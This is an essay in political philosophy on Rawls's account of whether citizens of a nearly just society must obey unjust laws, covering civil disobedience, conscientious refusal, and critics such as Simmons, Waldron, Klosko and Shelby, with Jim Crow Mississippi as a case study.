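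Rawls used slightly different tests in his 1964 essay. According to *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation*, he considered how just the constitution was and how deep the injustice went, but also whether the people who enacted the law intended the injustice and whether there was a realistic hope of repeal. The limits in §53 include neither intention nor the hope of repeal. Both return in a weaker form when Rawls discusses what people may do about an unjust law, which suggests that he came to see them as bearing more on how to respond to injustice than on whether the duty exists.

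### Civil disobedience

Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political breach of law, usually meant to change the law or policies of the government (p. 320). Protesters act openly, address the majority's sense of justice and accept legal punishment, even if they do not think they deserve it. Accepting punishment shows that they are sincere, and Rawls thinks this keeps their protest "within the limits of fidelity to law", although at the outer edge. It also separates them from the militant, who may try to escape punishment because he does not regard the constitution as even roughly just.

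Protesters also need not break the law they object to. If the government enacts a vague and harsh treason statute, it would be absurd to commit treason in protest, but people might break traffic or trespass laws instead. The limits in §53 do not explain why this is permissible. They release people from acquiescing in the denial of basic liberties, but the traffic laws may be just, and people still have a duty to comply with them. Rawls therefore has to say that other reasons can outweigh this duty. He sees the duty to comply as conflicting with the right to defend one's liberties and the duty to oppose injustice (p. 319). In §57 he gives three conditions under which this conflict is normally settled in favour of disobedience. He regards them as presumptions, so there will be exceptions.

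Rawls thinks civil disobedience should address a substantial and clear injustice, preferably one that blocks the removal of other injustices, as the loss of the vote does. He would normally restrict it to serious violations of equal liberty and blatant violations of fair equality of opportunity. These are often plain to see, whereas opinions about a tax code rest partly on what he calls "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". People find it hard to keep self-interest out of such questions, and even harder to convince others that they have. Unless a tax law is clearly designed to attack a basic liberty, he would leave it to ordinary politics.

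This makes the miners in case 2 a difficult case for Rawls. Their duty to comply is problematic because twelve unjust laws have fallen on them and none on anyone else. But if all twelve laws are economic, the miners lack the kind of grievance that normally justifies civil disobedience. It would be strange if they could quietly stop paying an unjust levy but could not refuse publicly and explain why. Rawls might reply that such a lopsided record is clear evidence of injustice even if each law by itself is debatable, or that a group that always loses probably lacks a fair chance to influence legislation, which is a matter of basic liberty. Both replies are plausible, and his conditions are only presumptions, but he does not discuss the case.

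People should also have made normal appeals to the majority in good faith, and these should have failed. Rawls does not require them to exhaust every legal means, since they could go on making speeches for ever. Their past efforts need only have shown that the majority is immovable or apathetic. In extreme cases they need not try legal means first. If a legislature bans the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, Rawls says, nobody could expect the sect to start with normal political opposition, and even civil disobedience might be "much too mild".

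His remaining condition applies when many groups have an equally good case. Suppose five minorities have suffered equally serious injustice for equally long, and all have appealed to the majority without success. The public may listen if two of them break the law in protest, but if all five do so at once, respect for the law may break down, or people may lose sight of what the protests are about. Rawls thinks the natural duty of justice then requires some restraint. A lottery or a rota would be fair in theory but "completely unrealistic", so he recommends an alliance in which the minorities coordinate their protests and each gets its opportunity.

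Rawls thinks this situation will rarely arise. When it does, the condition is hard on the minorities, who have to arrange to take turns protesting even though the majority could make the protests unnecessary by ending the injustice. He gives more weight to the majority's fault in §59, where he says that if justified civil disobedience threatens civic peace, the responsibility falls on those whose abuse of power justified it.

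A group that meets all three conditions has a right to disobey, but using it may still be unwise, for instance if the protest would only provoke harsh retaliation. Rawls also says the group must take into account possible injury to innocent third parties. He defends the right partly on the ground that it makes a nearly just society more stable. He argues that a majority has more reason to avoid serious violations of liberty if it knows people will resist them, whereas submission earns the contempt of those who commit the injustice and strengthens their intention to continue.

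Rawls holds that each person must decide whether these conditions are met, and that nobody can shift the blame for what they do onto a court or a legislature. People should judge by the political principles behind the constitution, not by their own interests. He doubts that this leads to anarchy as long as citizens' conceptions of justice agree well enough in practice, and he compares it to science, where researchers reach a good deal of agreement without any final authority. The comparison seems optimistic, because an experiment can sometimes settle a scientific dispute, but a group suffering from an injustice has no equivalent way to test whether its own judgment is biased. Rawls is aware of this bias, since he advises an injured group to presume that other groups' claims are as strong as its own.

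### Conscientious refusal

Conscientious refusal is noncompliance with a more or less direct legal order (p. 323). Rawls's examples include the early Christians who would not perform acts of piety for the pagan state, and Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute the flag. Unlike people who engage in civil disobedience, those who refuse do not appeal to the majority. They may have no hope of changing the law and may act on religious grounds that other citizens do not share. The authorities normally know about the refusal. Rawls uses the term conscientious evasion for cases where people disobey in secret, as some did with fugitive slave laws.

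Rawls thinks the law may sometimes override conscience. It may forbid human sacrifice, for example, even when the believers are sincere. He takes pacifists more seriously, because their view is close to the principles of justice and they remind other citizens of the wrongs that governments tend to commit in their name. When someone refuses to obey because of political principles of justice, Rawls thinks the refusal may be right by those principles, and that the person need not always try legal remedies first. For example, a soldier does not have to carry out an inherently evil command while he waits for an appeal to a higher authority.

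Rawls's example of the soldier is also the best evidence of what he thought about people who carry out injustice, since most of §53 concerns people who suffer it. The soldier may refuse to commit certain acts of war if he reasonably and conscientiously believes that they plainly violate the principles for the conduct of war. He still has a duty to obey, but Rawls explains that the soldier's natural duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice and evil to another" is stronger (p. 333). Rawls says similarly, but more abruptly, that complying with a law that would make us the agent of enslaving someone is "simply out of the question" (p. 325).

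Both examples are extreme. An official who seizes goods to collect an unjust food tax also inflicts an injustice, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a grave one. Rawls mentions the American writer Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax because paying would make him an agent of grave injustice to someone else. This example suggests that a person can be an agent of injustice merely by supplying the money for it. But Rawls uses it only to illustrate conscientious refusal, and does not say whether Thoreau was justified. He gives officials very little guidance about ordinary unjust laws.

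Conscription drastically interferes with basic liberties, so Rawls thinks that only the defence of liberty can justify it, including the liberty of people in other countries. A citizen may refuse to join the army if it is sufficiently evident that the government is conscripting people for a war of economic advantage or national power. If he is also likely to receive flagrantly unjust orders, he may have a duty to refuse, because once he is in the army he may be unable to resist them.

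Rawls prefers this selective refusal to a general pacifism. A state can easily exempt a few pacifists, and may even look generous, but people who judge particular wars challenge its claims directly. If enough of them refuse, the government may be unable to continue an unjust war. Rawls therefore wants citizens to be rather suspicious of their governments about war, and his tone here is very different from when he asks them to tolerate a bad tax.

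### Murray's question about "unjust"

In 1964, Murray asked whether by an unjust law Rawls meant one that violates "demonstrable rights of man and citizen" or one that merely damages the interests of a minority. A violation of rights raises a properly moral question, while damage to interests raises a political one about whether the law is prudent and serves the common good. The tax bill he discusses raises the political question, since it may hurt one income bracket precisely because it shares the cost of government fairly.

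If one adds his view that properly unjust laws do not bind at all, Rawls's argument seems to have no cases left to cover. Either a law only harms some group's interests, and then it may well be just and obeying it raises no special puzzle, or it violates people's rights, and then there is no duty to explain.

*On the Relationship of the Scope of a Special Obligation* (2023), a blog essay on fair play and civil disobedience, quotes a claim from Rawls's own essay that we sometimes have an obligation to obey what we think, "and think correctly", is an unjust law. Rawls was therefore referring to laws that are in fact unjust. But the claim leaves open what makes the judgment of injustice correct and whether the injustice consists in a violation of rights.

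*A Theory of Justice* gives a fuller answer, because its two principles supply a standard that does not depend on whose interests a law hurts. The laws in case 1 could all be unjust because they leave the least advantaged worse off than they need to be, and a citizen unaffected by them could recognise the injustice. Yet none of them violates the kind of right Murray described as inherent in the person and inalienable in the face of the state. Nobody has an inalienable right to a particular rate of tax, for example. These laws therefore fall between Murray's two classes, and Rawls thinks that laws of this kind can bind.

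Murray could still insist that people have a right to a just share of their society's wealth, and that a law depriving them of it is unjust in the strict sense. He and Rawls would then disagree about whether people have to put up with some violations of their rights for the sake of a procedure that everyone needs. Rawls gives an argument for his position, while Murray only asserts in his reply that he is not obliged. But Murray's complaint does show that Rawls's position depends heavily on the distinction between basic liberties and economic shares. A very bad economic law can harm a person more than a minor restriction on speech, and the limit on hardship in particular cases is the only protection §53 offers against a single economic law of that kind.

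### Obeying a law without judging it

Murray also complained that an obligation that holds only "other things being equal" does not solve the problem, because other things are often not equal. Walton thinks a duty to obey unjust laws is believable because other reasons can prevail over it. He uses this to argue against checking whether each law is just before deciding whether one has a duty to obey it.

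The political philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman thinks we can affirm a duty to obey just laws and deny any duty to obey unjust ones. Walton objects that this is incompatible with obedience as he understands it, because people who comply only with laws that pass a test of justice are not acting for a content-independent reason. Dudley Knowles suggests that content-independence could operate "only within an accepted domain", so that people would obey without question as long as the law stayed inside certain limits. Walton answers that they would still have to examine what the law requires to find out whether it is inside those limits, even if a glance is enough.

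This is a problem for Rawls because some of his limits are of this sort. Walton accepts that a duty to obey can depend on the justice of the whole system, so he does not object to the requirement of near justice. The requirement of an even spread may also survive, since a miner who asks whether his group has borne too much is examining the record of past laws, not the merits of the current one. But nobody can tell whether a law imposes too much hardship, or denies a basic liberty, without considering what that law requires.

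Walton's solution relies on the distinction Rawls takes from Ross between what one has a duty to do and what one ought to do, all things considered. The duty can then cover every law of a reasonably just state, even a very unjust law, although the law's injustice may outweigh the duty. A citizen can think about the law's merits as much as she likes, and if she then obeys, she does so despite her opinion of the law. A content-independent reason need not prevent her from considering other reasons. If it did, she could not even consider her duty to obey, which is one of those reasons.

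Whether a duty is absent or outweighed makes some practical difference. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I have to take a stranger to hospital, I am right to break it, but I owe my friend an explanation that I would not owe if I had never made the promise. On Walton's view, someone who rightly disobeys an unjust law is in the same position as the person who breaks the promise. This fits the civil disobedient quite well, since she gives notice, explains herself and accepts the penalty.

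Rawls's text supports Walton in places. Rawls says on page 309 that our duty to accept existing arrangements "may sometimes be overridden", and he describes the soldier's duty as outweighed. On page 308, however, he says that unjust laws are binding "provided that they do not exceed certain limits", which sounds like a limit on the duty itself. His reasons for the exception about basic liberties suggest the same. If the duty of justice could not have included a requirement to acquiesce, people never had a duty to acquiesce, and there is nothing for the injustice to outweigh.

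Rawls could avoid the difficulty by not using "obey" in Walton's sense. The duty he describes is to comply with the law so that the constitution can work. Suppose a nurse follows a doctor's instructions unless they are plainly dangerous. She gives a patient his tablets at eight rather than nine simply because the doctor said eight, but she would refuse to give him a lethal dose. It seems natural to say that she is still following instructions, within limits. If Walton denies that she obeys, he may be right about the word, but the hospital can still rely on her. A constitution can likewise work if citizens pay an unjust tax because it is the law but would refuse to help disenfranchise their neighbours.

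Walton allows one kind of justice to matter for each individual law. Following the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, he points out that people can obey only laws they can know, so officials have to publish laws, make them clear and consistent, and not apply them to past conduct. This requirement does not conflict with content-independence, since one can check whether the legislature has published a law without judging whether what it requires is just.

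## The view that the duty of justice does not require obedience to law

The limits on a duty to obey the law matter only if people have that duty. Some philosophers agree that everyone should support justice but deny that this gives people a general duty to obey the law, even when the law is just. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, makes the best-known case for this view. He objects to the first half of Rawls's duty of justice, which requires people to comply with just institutions that "apply to us", but does not object to the second half, which requires them to help set up just institutions where there are none.

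Simmons thinks many people complain about their government, often with good reason, but still feel bound to support their own country's institutions in a way they don't feel bound to support any other country's. He thinks a theory of political obligation has to explain this special bond, if it exists. He later called this the particularity requirement. In a 2007 article that Walton quotes, he says a theory must show why people owe obedience specially to one particular society "above all others".

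Consent theories meet the requirement easily. A New Zealander who has promised to obey the laws of New Zealand has made no such promise to France. A natural duty is harder to reconcile with it, and Waldron (1993) explains why in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* before trying to defend such a duty. If New Zealand and France are both just, and people have a duty to support just institutions as such, the New Zealander has the same reason to support the French courts as her own.

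Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* lecture notes take the words "apply to us" to be Rawls's way of meeting the requirement. French law, for example, does not apply to someone who lives in Auckland. But we still need to know what it means for an institution to apply to someone, and why that should create a duty.

### The institute in Montana

Simmons acknowledges the easy answer that a country's institutions apply to its permanent residents. He thinks Rawls probably had this in mind, but he doubts that it can support a duty. He imagines a group in Montana founding an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, funded by dues from philosophers. It circulates papers, creates jobs and pays special unemployment benefits, all strictly according to justice. At first it operates only in the West, but then it expands, and a philosopher in the East receives a request for his dues.

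The institute applies to the philosopher in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers. He may even benefit from it one day. Perhaps he ought to pay, since the institute is a good thing, but Simmons thinks he clearly has no duty to. "People cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just," he writes. An institution applies to someone in this weak sense if he merely fits some morally neutral description, such as "philosopher" or, it seems, "resident of New Zealand".

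In a stronger sense, an institution applies to someone only if he has done something to bring himself under it, such as consenting to it or accepting its benefits. The philosopher who joins the institute and cashes its cheques would then have to pay. But Waldron points out that this gives up what was distinctive about a natural duty, because the obligation now comes from the consent or acceptance. Rawls turned to the natural duty because most citizens have done nothing of the kind, so the duty would bind hardly anyone on this stronger reading, and it does not bind people on the weak one.

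Simmons also answers two of Rawls's arguments in §51 against making the tie voluntary. Rawls argues that the parties would gain nothing by requiring consent. Simmons replies that such a requirement protects people from ties to governments they find unsuitable for any reason, not only injustice, and that they lose this wider protection under a natural duty. Rawls also argues that citizens would doubt whether their neighbours were bound. Simmons replies that they could just as reasonably doubt whether the mere "application" of an institution binds anyone.

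This argument does not depend on a law's being unjust, since the institute in Montana is perfectly just and the philosopher still owes it nothing. If the argument works, it undermines an early step in Rawls's account of unjust laws, the claim that citizens of a nearly just society have a duty to support its constitution. The later steps, about majority rule and the mistakes majorities make, cannot give people a duty to accept the results of a procedure to which they had no tie. Losing this duty also matters more for unjust laws than for just ones, because people usually have no independent reason to obey an unjust law.

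### Supporting a constitution without obeying every law

Someone who accepts a tie to the constitution can still ask why supporting it requires obeying every law made under it. A citizen might vote, serve on juries, refuse to bribe officials and defend the constitution against a coup, yet ignore a petty licensing rule when doing so harms no one. Rawls includes compliance in the duty of justice, so he has to explain why the parties in the original position would include it. His main answer is that just institutions need to be stable. But constitutions survive much disobedience, and Klosko notes that essential public goods depend on large-scale cooperation, not on everyone's cooperation.

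If the state can spare some people from a burden, Klosko thinks the parties would want it to choose them by a fair method, such as a draft lottery, rather than let people excuse themselves. This is sensible, but it appeals to fairness towards those who comply, and Rawls had given fairness only a supporting role, at least for ordinary citizens. In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) complains that natural-duty theories in general ignore reciprocity, by which he means making an appropriate return for benefits received.

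### How much the duty can ask

Klosko bases the duty to obey on fairness because he thinks a natural duty faces a dilemma over how much it can demand. If the duty lapses when compliance becomes too burdensome, it is too weak to support a state that has to raise taxes and an army.

Klosko argues that a duty strong enough to sustain a state would not be natural. The parties would accept such heavy burdens only in return for things they cannot live decently without, such as public order and defence. Each person would then owe support only to the state that supplies him with these things. But Rawls says that natural duties hold between all people, whatever institutions they share.

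The first half of this dilemma relies on applying the clause about cost to the duty to comply, but Rawls's wording counts against that reading. In both §19 (p. 99) and §51 (pp. 293–294), he attaches the clause to the duty to help establish new institutions, and he does not limit the cost of complying with existing ones in either place.

Klosko knows this, but he finds some contrary evidence in Rawls's discussion of heroic and self-sacrificing acts (p. 100). Rawls mentions there "the exemption which the natural duties allow", and says that we are released from the duty to bring about a great good when it would require a considerable sacrifice. Klosko thinks this exemption may apply to every natural duty, though he leaves the question open. It probably doesn't, because Rawls goes on to describe these exemptions as "included in the formulation of the natural duties", and his formulation of the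 duty to comply includes none. His formulation of the duty not to injure people includes none either, and he can hardly have meant that we may injure someone whenever avoiding it would require a considerable sacrifice.

The objection works better against Simmons, who does apply the limit to support for existing governments. In a passage Klosko quotes, Simmons says people have a duty to support just government "at least when this involves no great cost to ourselves". Klosko replies that such a duty cannot uphold the state's central services, so giving up political obligation would have more serious consequences than Simmons believes.

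The second half of the dilemma proves less than it seems to. Everyone has a duty to rescue people in danger, but each person's position determines whom they must help. If a child falls into the pond in front of me, I am the one who has to pull her out. In the same way, everyone could have a duty to do their share in whatever just institutions govern the place where they live. Natural duties can also be very demanding. For example, a starving man may not kill someone for food, even if he will die without it.

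But Klosko is right that the parties need a reason to accept such a heavy burden. Rawls partly answers this for unjust laws, because the delegates in §53 refuse hardships that weigh too heavily in any particular case. Their refusal limits what an unjust law can require, even though the clause about cost does not. A just law can require more, including a soldier's life in a war to defend liberty, and in such cases Rawls has to rely on the argument from stability.

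### Insiders and outsiders

Waldron tries to explain how an institution can apply to someone who has never agreed to it. In his example, a father called Hobbes decides to divide a cake equally among his five children. Calvin, the boy next door, points out that the principle "to each an equal amount of cake" entitles him to a slice too. Hobbes answers that he meant each of his own children. The restriction need not be arbitrary, since Calvin's parents may already have served cake at home. Waldron calls such a principle "range-limited" because it deals with only some people's claims.

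Waldron borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant to show that a state may limit its justice in the same way. People who live side by side will come into conflict over land and goods, even if they all mean well, because each will act on his own view of what is just. They need common institutions to settle these conflicts, and they can't wait for the whole human race to join, so they must start with their neighbours. Waldron treats the resulting borders as provisional. He is uneasy about pursuing justice among New Zealanders while ignoring people in Bangladesh, who are much poorer, and he suggests that a Bangladeshi who interfered to bring about a just global distribution might do nothing wrong.

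People have different duties toward an institution of this kind. Insiders, the people whose claims it exists to settle, must keep to their fair shares and let its officials decide disputes about what those shares are. Outsiders only have to refrain from undermining it. So a New Zealander has to accept the rulings of New Zealand's tax office, while most people in France need only avoid interfering with it.

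Waldron illustrates the outsider's duty with the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing an activist. Waldron says it is widely believed that French officials then urged the agents to lie in the New Zealand courts. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had probably not benefited from them, but many people would say it was wrong to obstruct the trial. Waldron thinks only a duty towards just institutions everywhere can explain this.

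Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, is less sure. He points out that the officials thought they were defending France's rights, and that lying is wrong in any case. These points weaken the example, but the distinction between insiders and outsiders does not depend on it.

Waldron then returns to Simmons's Montana institute. He says that an institution can be just in how it operates, or just in the sense that it does something justice requires. The institute treats its members fairly, but justice doesn't require special unemployment benefits for philosophers, so a philosopher may decline to pay. Waldron accepts that we might have to send the institute a cheque if it instead helped homeless people who were entitled to more than they were getting, was effective, and was the only organisation dealing with the problem. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but wonders whether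 the discomfort comes from our own bad faith about justice.

Waldron holds that a state can bind people only if it is just, effective and legitimate. A state is legitimate, in his sense, if there is a good reason to treat it, and not some rival, as the organisation that does justice in the territory. Two sets of courts with equally fair but incompatible rules would bring back the conflict that people set up courts to avoid. Usually a state is legitimate if it is already dominant and unchallenged. People can also single out a state by supporting it, but those who never supported it have to comply as well.

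This is a good answer to the charge that "apply" has no useful sense between a neutral description and a voluntary act. Residents have claims against each other that somebody has to settle. Simmons can still object that he never asked for the state's help, and Waldron admits that a defender of natural duty must at some point simply insist that an organisation can impose itself on people in this way. Waldron seems to have the stronger argument about courts, police and the basic rules of property, because a person who rejects these makes himself the judge of what he owes his neighbours. It is less clear that he can explain a duty to pay for a national opera. Justice may permit a state to fund one but presumably doesn't require it, and much the same is true of the institute for philosophers.

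Waldron's reply also does not cover unjust laws, since he discusses only just institutions and leaves those that fall short for later articles. His argument extends somewhat further, because a resident who accepted only the rulings he agreed with would not really be letting officials settle anything. So insiders should probably accept honest mistakes about what justice requires. But if the majority that passes the unjust food tax does not care whether the tax is just, the law is hardly a mistaken attempt to do justice, and Rawls would need his own argument about majority rule to show that people have to pay.

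### Does the duty need to be special?

Walton thinks Simmons was wrong to impose the particularity requirement at all. Simmons supports it by appealing to the widespread belief that citizens have a special bond with their own state. But he distrusts another widespread belief, that people have a duty to obey the law, because rulers benefit from that belief and have many ways of instilling it. Walton replies that rulers benefit just as much from a belief in special bonds. He quotes the legal philosopher William Edmundson, who sees no reason why the intuition about particularity should be "any more sacrosanct" than the intuition that political obligations exist.

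Walton suspects that one can defend the requirement only by assuming that politics is about the citizen's special bond with the state. He prefers the philosopher Raymond Geuss's broader view, on which politics is about power and how people get things done collectively. On that view, a duty to obey might apply mainly to one's own state, but it need not. People could also have a duty to obey international law, and not merely a secondary one.

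Simmons worries that people would then owe obedience to two authorities whose demands conflict, and he finds even dual citizenship morally untenable. Walton is right to find this puzzling, since Simmons accepts that duties can conflict and that one can outweigh another. If a man has promised to be in two places at the same time, he can't keep both promises, but that doesn't show that promises aren't binding.

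Dropping the requirement of a special bond answers the complaint that a natural duty ties people to too many states, but it doesn't rescue Rawls's argument. The philosopher who asks why he has to pay the institute in Montana wants to know why a just organisation's demand binds him at all, and to answer him, a defender of Rawls still needs something like Waldron's account. In his final chapter, Simmons accepts a duty to support just governments everywhere, and denies only that this amounts to a duty to obey.

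### What remains when the law is unjust

People who reject the duty still recognize other reasons to obey the law. Simmons says we will normally have good reasons to obey, the same ones we have when we are abroad. Tunick sorts these reasons by the kind of law. Murder and theft are wrong whether or not the state is just. People drive on the right in France because everyone else does and the police will fine them if they don't. He calls this reason prudential, though a driver on the wrong side also endangers other people. Where a law has no such reason behind it, he thinks a theory of natural duty can give the wrong answer. He imagines a New Zealander visiting Georgia when it had a law against consensual homosexual sodomy. If Georgia is reasonably just, the theory seems to require the visitor to obey. Tunick thinks the visitor's only reason to obey is to avoid punishment.

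Rawls would probably agree with Tunick about that law, since it arguably denies a basic liberty and nobody has to acquiesce in that. They would also agree about murder. Their views differ on laws like the unjust food tax, which takes away no basic liberty and imposes a bearable burden. Someone who denies the duty to obey may still have good reasons to pay the tax. The revenue may keep a hospital open, other people may have to make up what he withholds, and he may be able to support a fairly just government at little cost to himself. An official who promised to uphold the tax laws also has her promise to consider. All of these reasons depend on the facts, so they will not always apply.

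Suppose a man buys untaxed bread from a neighbour for cash. Nobody will find out, and the treasury loses a few pence. Rawls would say that the man has a duty to pay the tax and that the law's injustice does not by itself excuse him. If the duty of justice does not require obedience to law, he does nothing wrong, or his only wrong is that he costs the treasury a few pence. If he runs a supermarket chain and evades enough tax to close a hospital, he acts wrongly on both views.

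They also differ over what the reasons for breaking a law must outweigh. If protesters block a road because of the food tax, Rawls weighs their cause against both a duty to obey the traffic laws and any harm they do. Someone who denies the duty weighs the cause only against the harm, such as delaying an ambulance, and so will sometimes approve of a protest that Rawls would reject.

Rawls could reply that if everyone reasoned like the man with the bread, many small losses would add up to a large one, and people would stop trusting each other to pay. Whether this would happen depends on why people obey now. Simmons suspects that people obey largely out of habit, fear of punishment and the belief that some of what the law forbids is wrong in itself. If he is right, most would keep paying for their bread even if they didn't believe in a duty to obey.

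## The view that people under lasting injustice owe less obedience, or owe resistance

Other critics of Rawls focus on people whose families have suffered injustice for generations. These critics need not share Simmons's general doubts about a duty to obey. They can accept that citizens of a fairly just country owe obedience, but argue that people under serious and lasting injustice owe less or none. Some add that everyone in a country with such injustice has a duty to resist.

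They most often return to the example of the American South under Jim Crow. Jim Crow was the system of laws and customs that, from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s, separated Black Americans from white Americans and kept most Black Americans there out of politics.

### Mississippi before 1965

In 1888 Mississippi required railways to carry Black and white passengers separately. Its constitution of 1890 required separate schools, banned marriage between Black and white people and made voters pay a poll tax. It also required anyone who wanted to vote to read a section of the constitution, or to understand it or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it when an official read it aloud. White registrars decided who had passed.

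The system lasted about seventy-five years. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in hotels, restaurants and similar places, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests. The United States Commission on Civil Rights estimated in 1968 that only 6.7 per cent of voting-age Black Mississippians had been registered to vote just before the 1965 Act, compared with 69.9 per cent of voting-age white residents.

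The denial of basic liberties is the plainest failure to meet Rawls's conditions. Nearly all Black adults had lost the vote, and many had no secure freedom of the person. *A Duty to Resist* (Delmas 2018) describes what happened to the Freedom Riders, Black and white activists who rode buses together through the South in 1961. Mobs beat them in South Carolina and Alabama, and in Birmingham the police commissioner and his men joined in. In Jackson, Mississippi, the police arrested nearly a hundred of them under a new breach-of-the-peace statute.

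The requirement that the burdens of injustice be spread evenly is just as clearly unmet. A Black Mississippian born in 1890 could have lived to old age without seeing these burdens fall on any other group.

The limit on hardship gives more mixed results, because Rawls applies it to particular cases. Considered alone, the rule about bus seats might seem humiliating but bearable. The school laws were much worse, because the state spent far less on Black children than on white ones and could ruin their prospects before they grew up.

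The remaining condition is near justice, which for Rawls requires a democracy. A state that kept about 93 per cent of its Black adults off the electoral register was hardly a democracy. Whether the United States as a whole was nearly just is more contested.

The phrase "permanent minority" is also slightly misleading here. Black people made up most of Mississippi's population in 1890 and remained the majority until the 1930s. Most of them could not vote, so they were not being repeatedly outvoted. Rawls asks citizens to accept the mistakes of majority rule, but the segregation laws did not come from majority rule.

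Medearis (2026) draws on the legal history of strikes, boycotts and mass street protests to argue that people who disobey the law are not necessarily disobeying democratic authority, even in liberal constitutional states. The Freedom Riders are an example. Delmas explains that the Supreme Court had ruled segregation in interstate travel unlawful in 1946, and that southern authorities had ignored the ruling. The riders broke local rules that officials were enforcing in defiance of the Court.

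Rawls's own conditions therefore give Black Mississippians no duty to comply with these laws. Most critics would agree with that result, but they object to how he frames the subject and to what he leaves out.

### Whether the protesters thought their societies nearly just

Theorists usually assume that breaking the law needs a special justification because people have a duty to obey it. Lyons (1998), in *Moral Judgment, Historical Reality, and Civil Disobedience*, questions that assumption for societies with slavery or segregation. He also argues that theorists misdescribe the views of the most famous resisters, because Henry David Thoreau, Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King did not regard their societies as nearly just.

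He seems to be right about Thoreau, who wrote in *Resistance to Civil Government* that he could not "for an instant" recognise as his own a government that was also the slave's government. Thoreau was a free white man in Massachusetts, so he was not complaining about his own treatment.

Gandhi is also an easy case, since British India was not a democracy and so Rawls's theory did not cover it. Delmas quotes Gandhi as saying that it is proper to support a government while its actions are bearable, but that a citizen has a duty to withdraw support when those actions hurt him or his nation.

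King is harder to classify. In a note to his definition of civil disobedience (p. 320), Rawls concedes that Thoreau's essay suggests a broader meaning, but says that King's "Letter from Birmingham City Jail" contains a view similar to his own. The letter gives Rawls some support, because King asks people who break unjust laws to do so openly and accept the penalty. But King could have respected the rule of law and still judged the law of Alabama deeply unjust. Accepting prison was also an effective way to win over onlookers. And Lyons quotes King as saying that Black Americans would not stop until they had "absolute and unqualified freedom and equality", which suggests that he wanted more than the correction of a few faults in a mostly just society.

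Crooked Timber's *Book Note* (2022) discusses Erin Pineda's *Seeing Like an Activist*, a study of the civil rights movement. On the usual account of the movement, a nearly just republic made up largely of white citizens already existed. The protesters' task was to tell those citizens about an anomaly, the exclusion of Black people, so that their consciences would move them to act. Pineda thinks people now use this mistaken account to scold later movements, such as Black Lives Matter, for falling short of the standards of the 1960s.

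Rawls's theory of civil disobedience could still be right about what protesters owe in a nearly just society, even if the best-known protesters lived in unjust ones. But his defenders then cannot cite King as evidence that the theory fits real protest, and nobody should use its conditions to judge whether the Freedom Riders behaved properly.

### A wrongful beginning

Simmons (2010), in *Disobedience and Its Objects*, thinks that Rawls largely set the terms of the modern debate about civil disobedience. Rawls looks for what Simmons calls structural injustice, which is injustice in the rules of a society's basic structure. He does not ask how the state came to rule its subjects.

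Sreedhar (2010), in *Anarchism, Historical Illegitimacy, and Civil Disobedience*, explains what Simmons calls "historical illegitimacy". If a state brings a group under its power by a serious wrong, such as kidnapping or conquest, the wrong taints its authority over that group from then on. The same state can be legitimate for some citizens and illegitimate for others. Members of the wronged group may then disobey to defy or repair the original wrong, not only to change a current law.

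Simmons imagines that Thoreau's United States has abolished slavery, given up its wars of expansion and granted everyone equal rights. He thinks Rawls would have no objection left to this state. But many of its people would live under its rule only because slavers had brought them or their parents there, or because the government had seized their land. Simmons does not see how the mere passage of time could give the state authority over them. If he is right, the Voting Rights Act could not by itself have settled whether the descendants of slaves in Mississippi owed obedience.

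Sreedhar doubts that the example shows as much as it seems to. Simple legal reform would leave behind poverty, stolen property and contempt, and these are present injustices. To test the effect of history alone, she says, we have to imagine a perfectly just society in which only the memory of the wrong remains. When she imagines this, she no longer has the strong sense that something urgently needs a remedy. She suspects that Simmons's argument gets much of its force from the structural injustice he meant to set aside.

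She also asks which groups count. Refugees who fled to the United States did not come freely either, and in some cases, such as Haiti, American interference helped drive them out. If their subjection is illegitimate too, very few states have legitimate authority over all their people. Many descendants of the original victims also have mixed ancestry, so it is unclear who inherits the complaint.

Sreedhar's stricter test seems fair. But Simmons has found a real gap in theories of natural duty. Rawls speaks of institutions that "exist and apply to us" and does not ask how they came to apply. Waldron normally counts a state as legitimate if it is dominant and unchallenged, which a conqueror can achieve by force. Simmons mentions lawsuits in which Native American tribes complained about how the United States had taken their territory, not about how it currently treated them. A defender of Rawls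 could reply that unreturned land and unpaid compensation are injustices in the present basic structure. That would cover much of what wronged groups want, though perhaps not the claim of a tribe that would rather govern itself than receive compensation.

### Shelby on what the oppressed still owe

In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), the American political philosopher Tommie Shelby uses much of Rawls's theory to work out what residents of poor Black neighbourhoods in today's American cities owe to other people.

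He distinguishes civic obligations from natural duties. Citizens have civic obligations to each other as members of a shared scheme of cooperation, including an obligation to obey its laws. These obligations depend on reciprocity. If the scheme gives some people far less than a fair share and denies them equal standing, their civic obligations lapse once the injustice is serious enough. They still have natural duties, such as the duty not to be cruel, because those duties never depended on the scheme.

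Suppose a young man in one of these neighbourhoods sells untaxed cigarettes. If the injustice he lives under is serious enough, he may not be breaching any obligation to his fellow citizens. But if he robs a neighbour at gunpoint, he wrongs her, however badly the state has treated them both. He still has the natural duty of justice, which gives him a reason to help make his society more just.

Rawls agrees with much of this. *A Theory of Injustice for Truly Disadvantaged Blacks* (Los Angeles Review of Books) describes the two philosophers as "of one mind" that people need not submit to intolerable injustice. Rawls says in §52 (p. 302) that unjust social arrangements are "a kind of extortion, even violence" and that consent to them does not bind.

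Shelby's account better explains who still has obligations when a society is not nearly just, which Rawls leaves unclear. Rawls's duty to comply then seems to lapse for everyone, including a rich man in a safe suburb who has benefited greatly from the injustice. He would be free to stop paying an unpopular tax because of how the state treats other people. If obligations depend on reciprocity, as in Shelby's account, the rich man still owes a return for what he has received, while the young man with the cigarettes may not.

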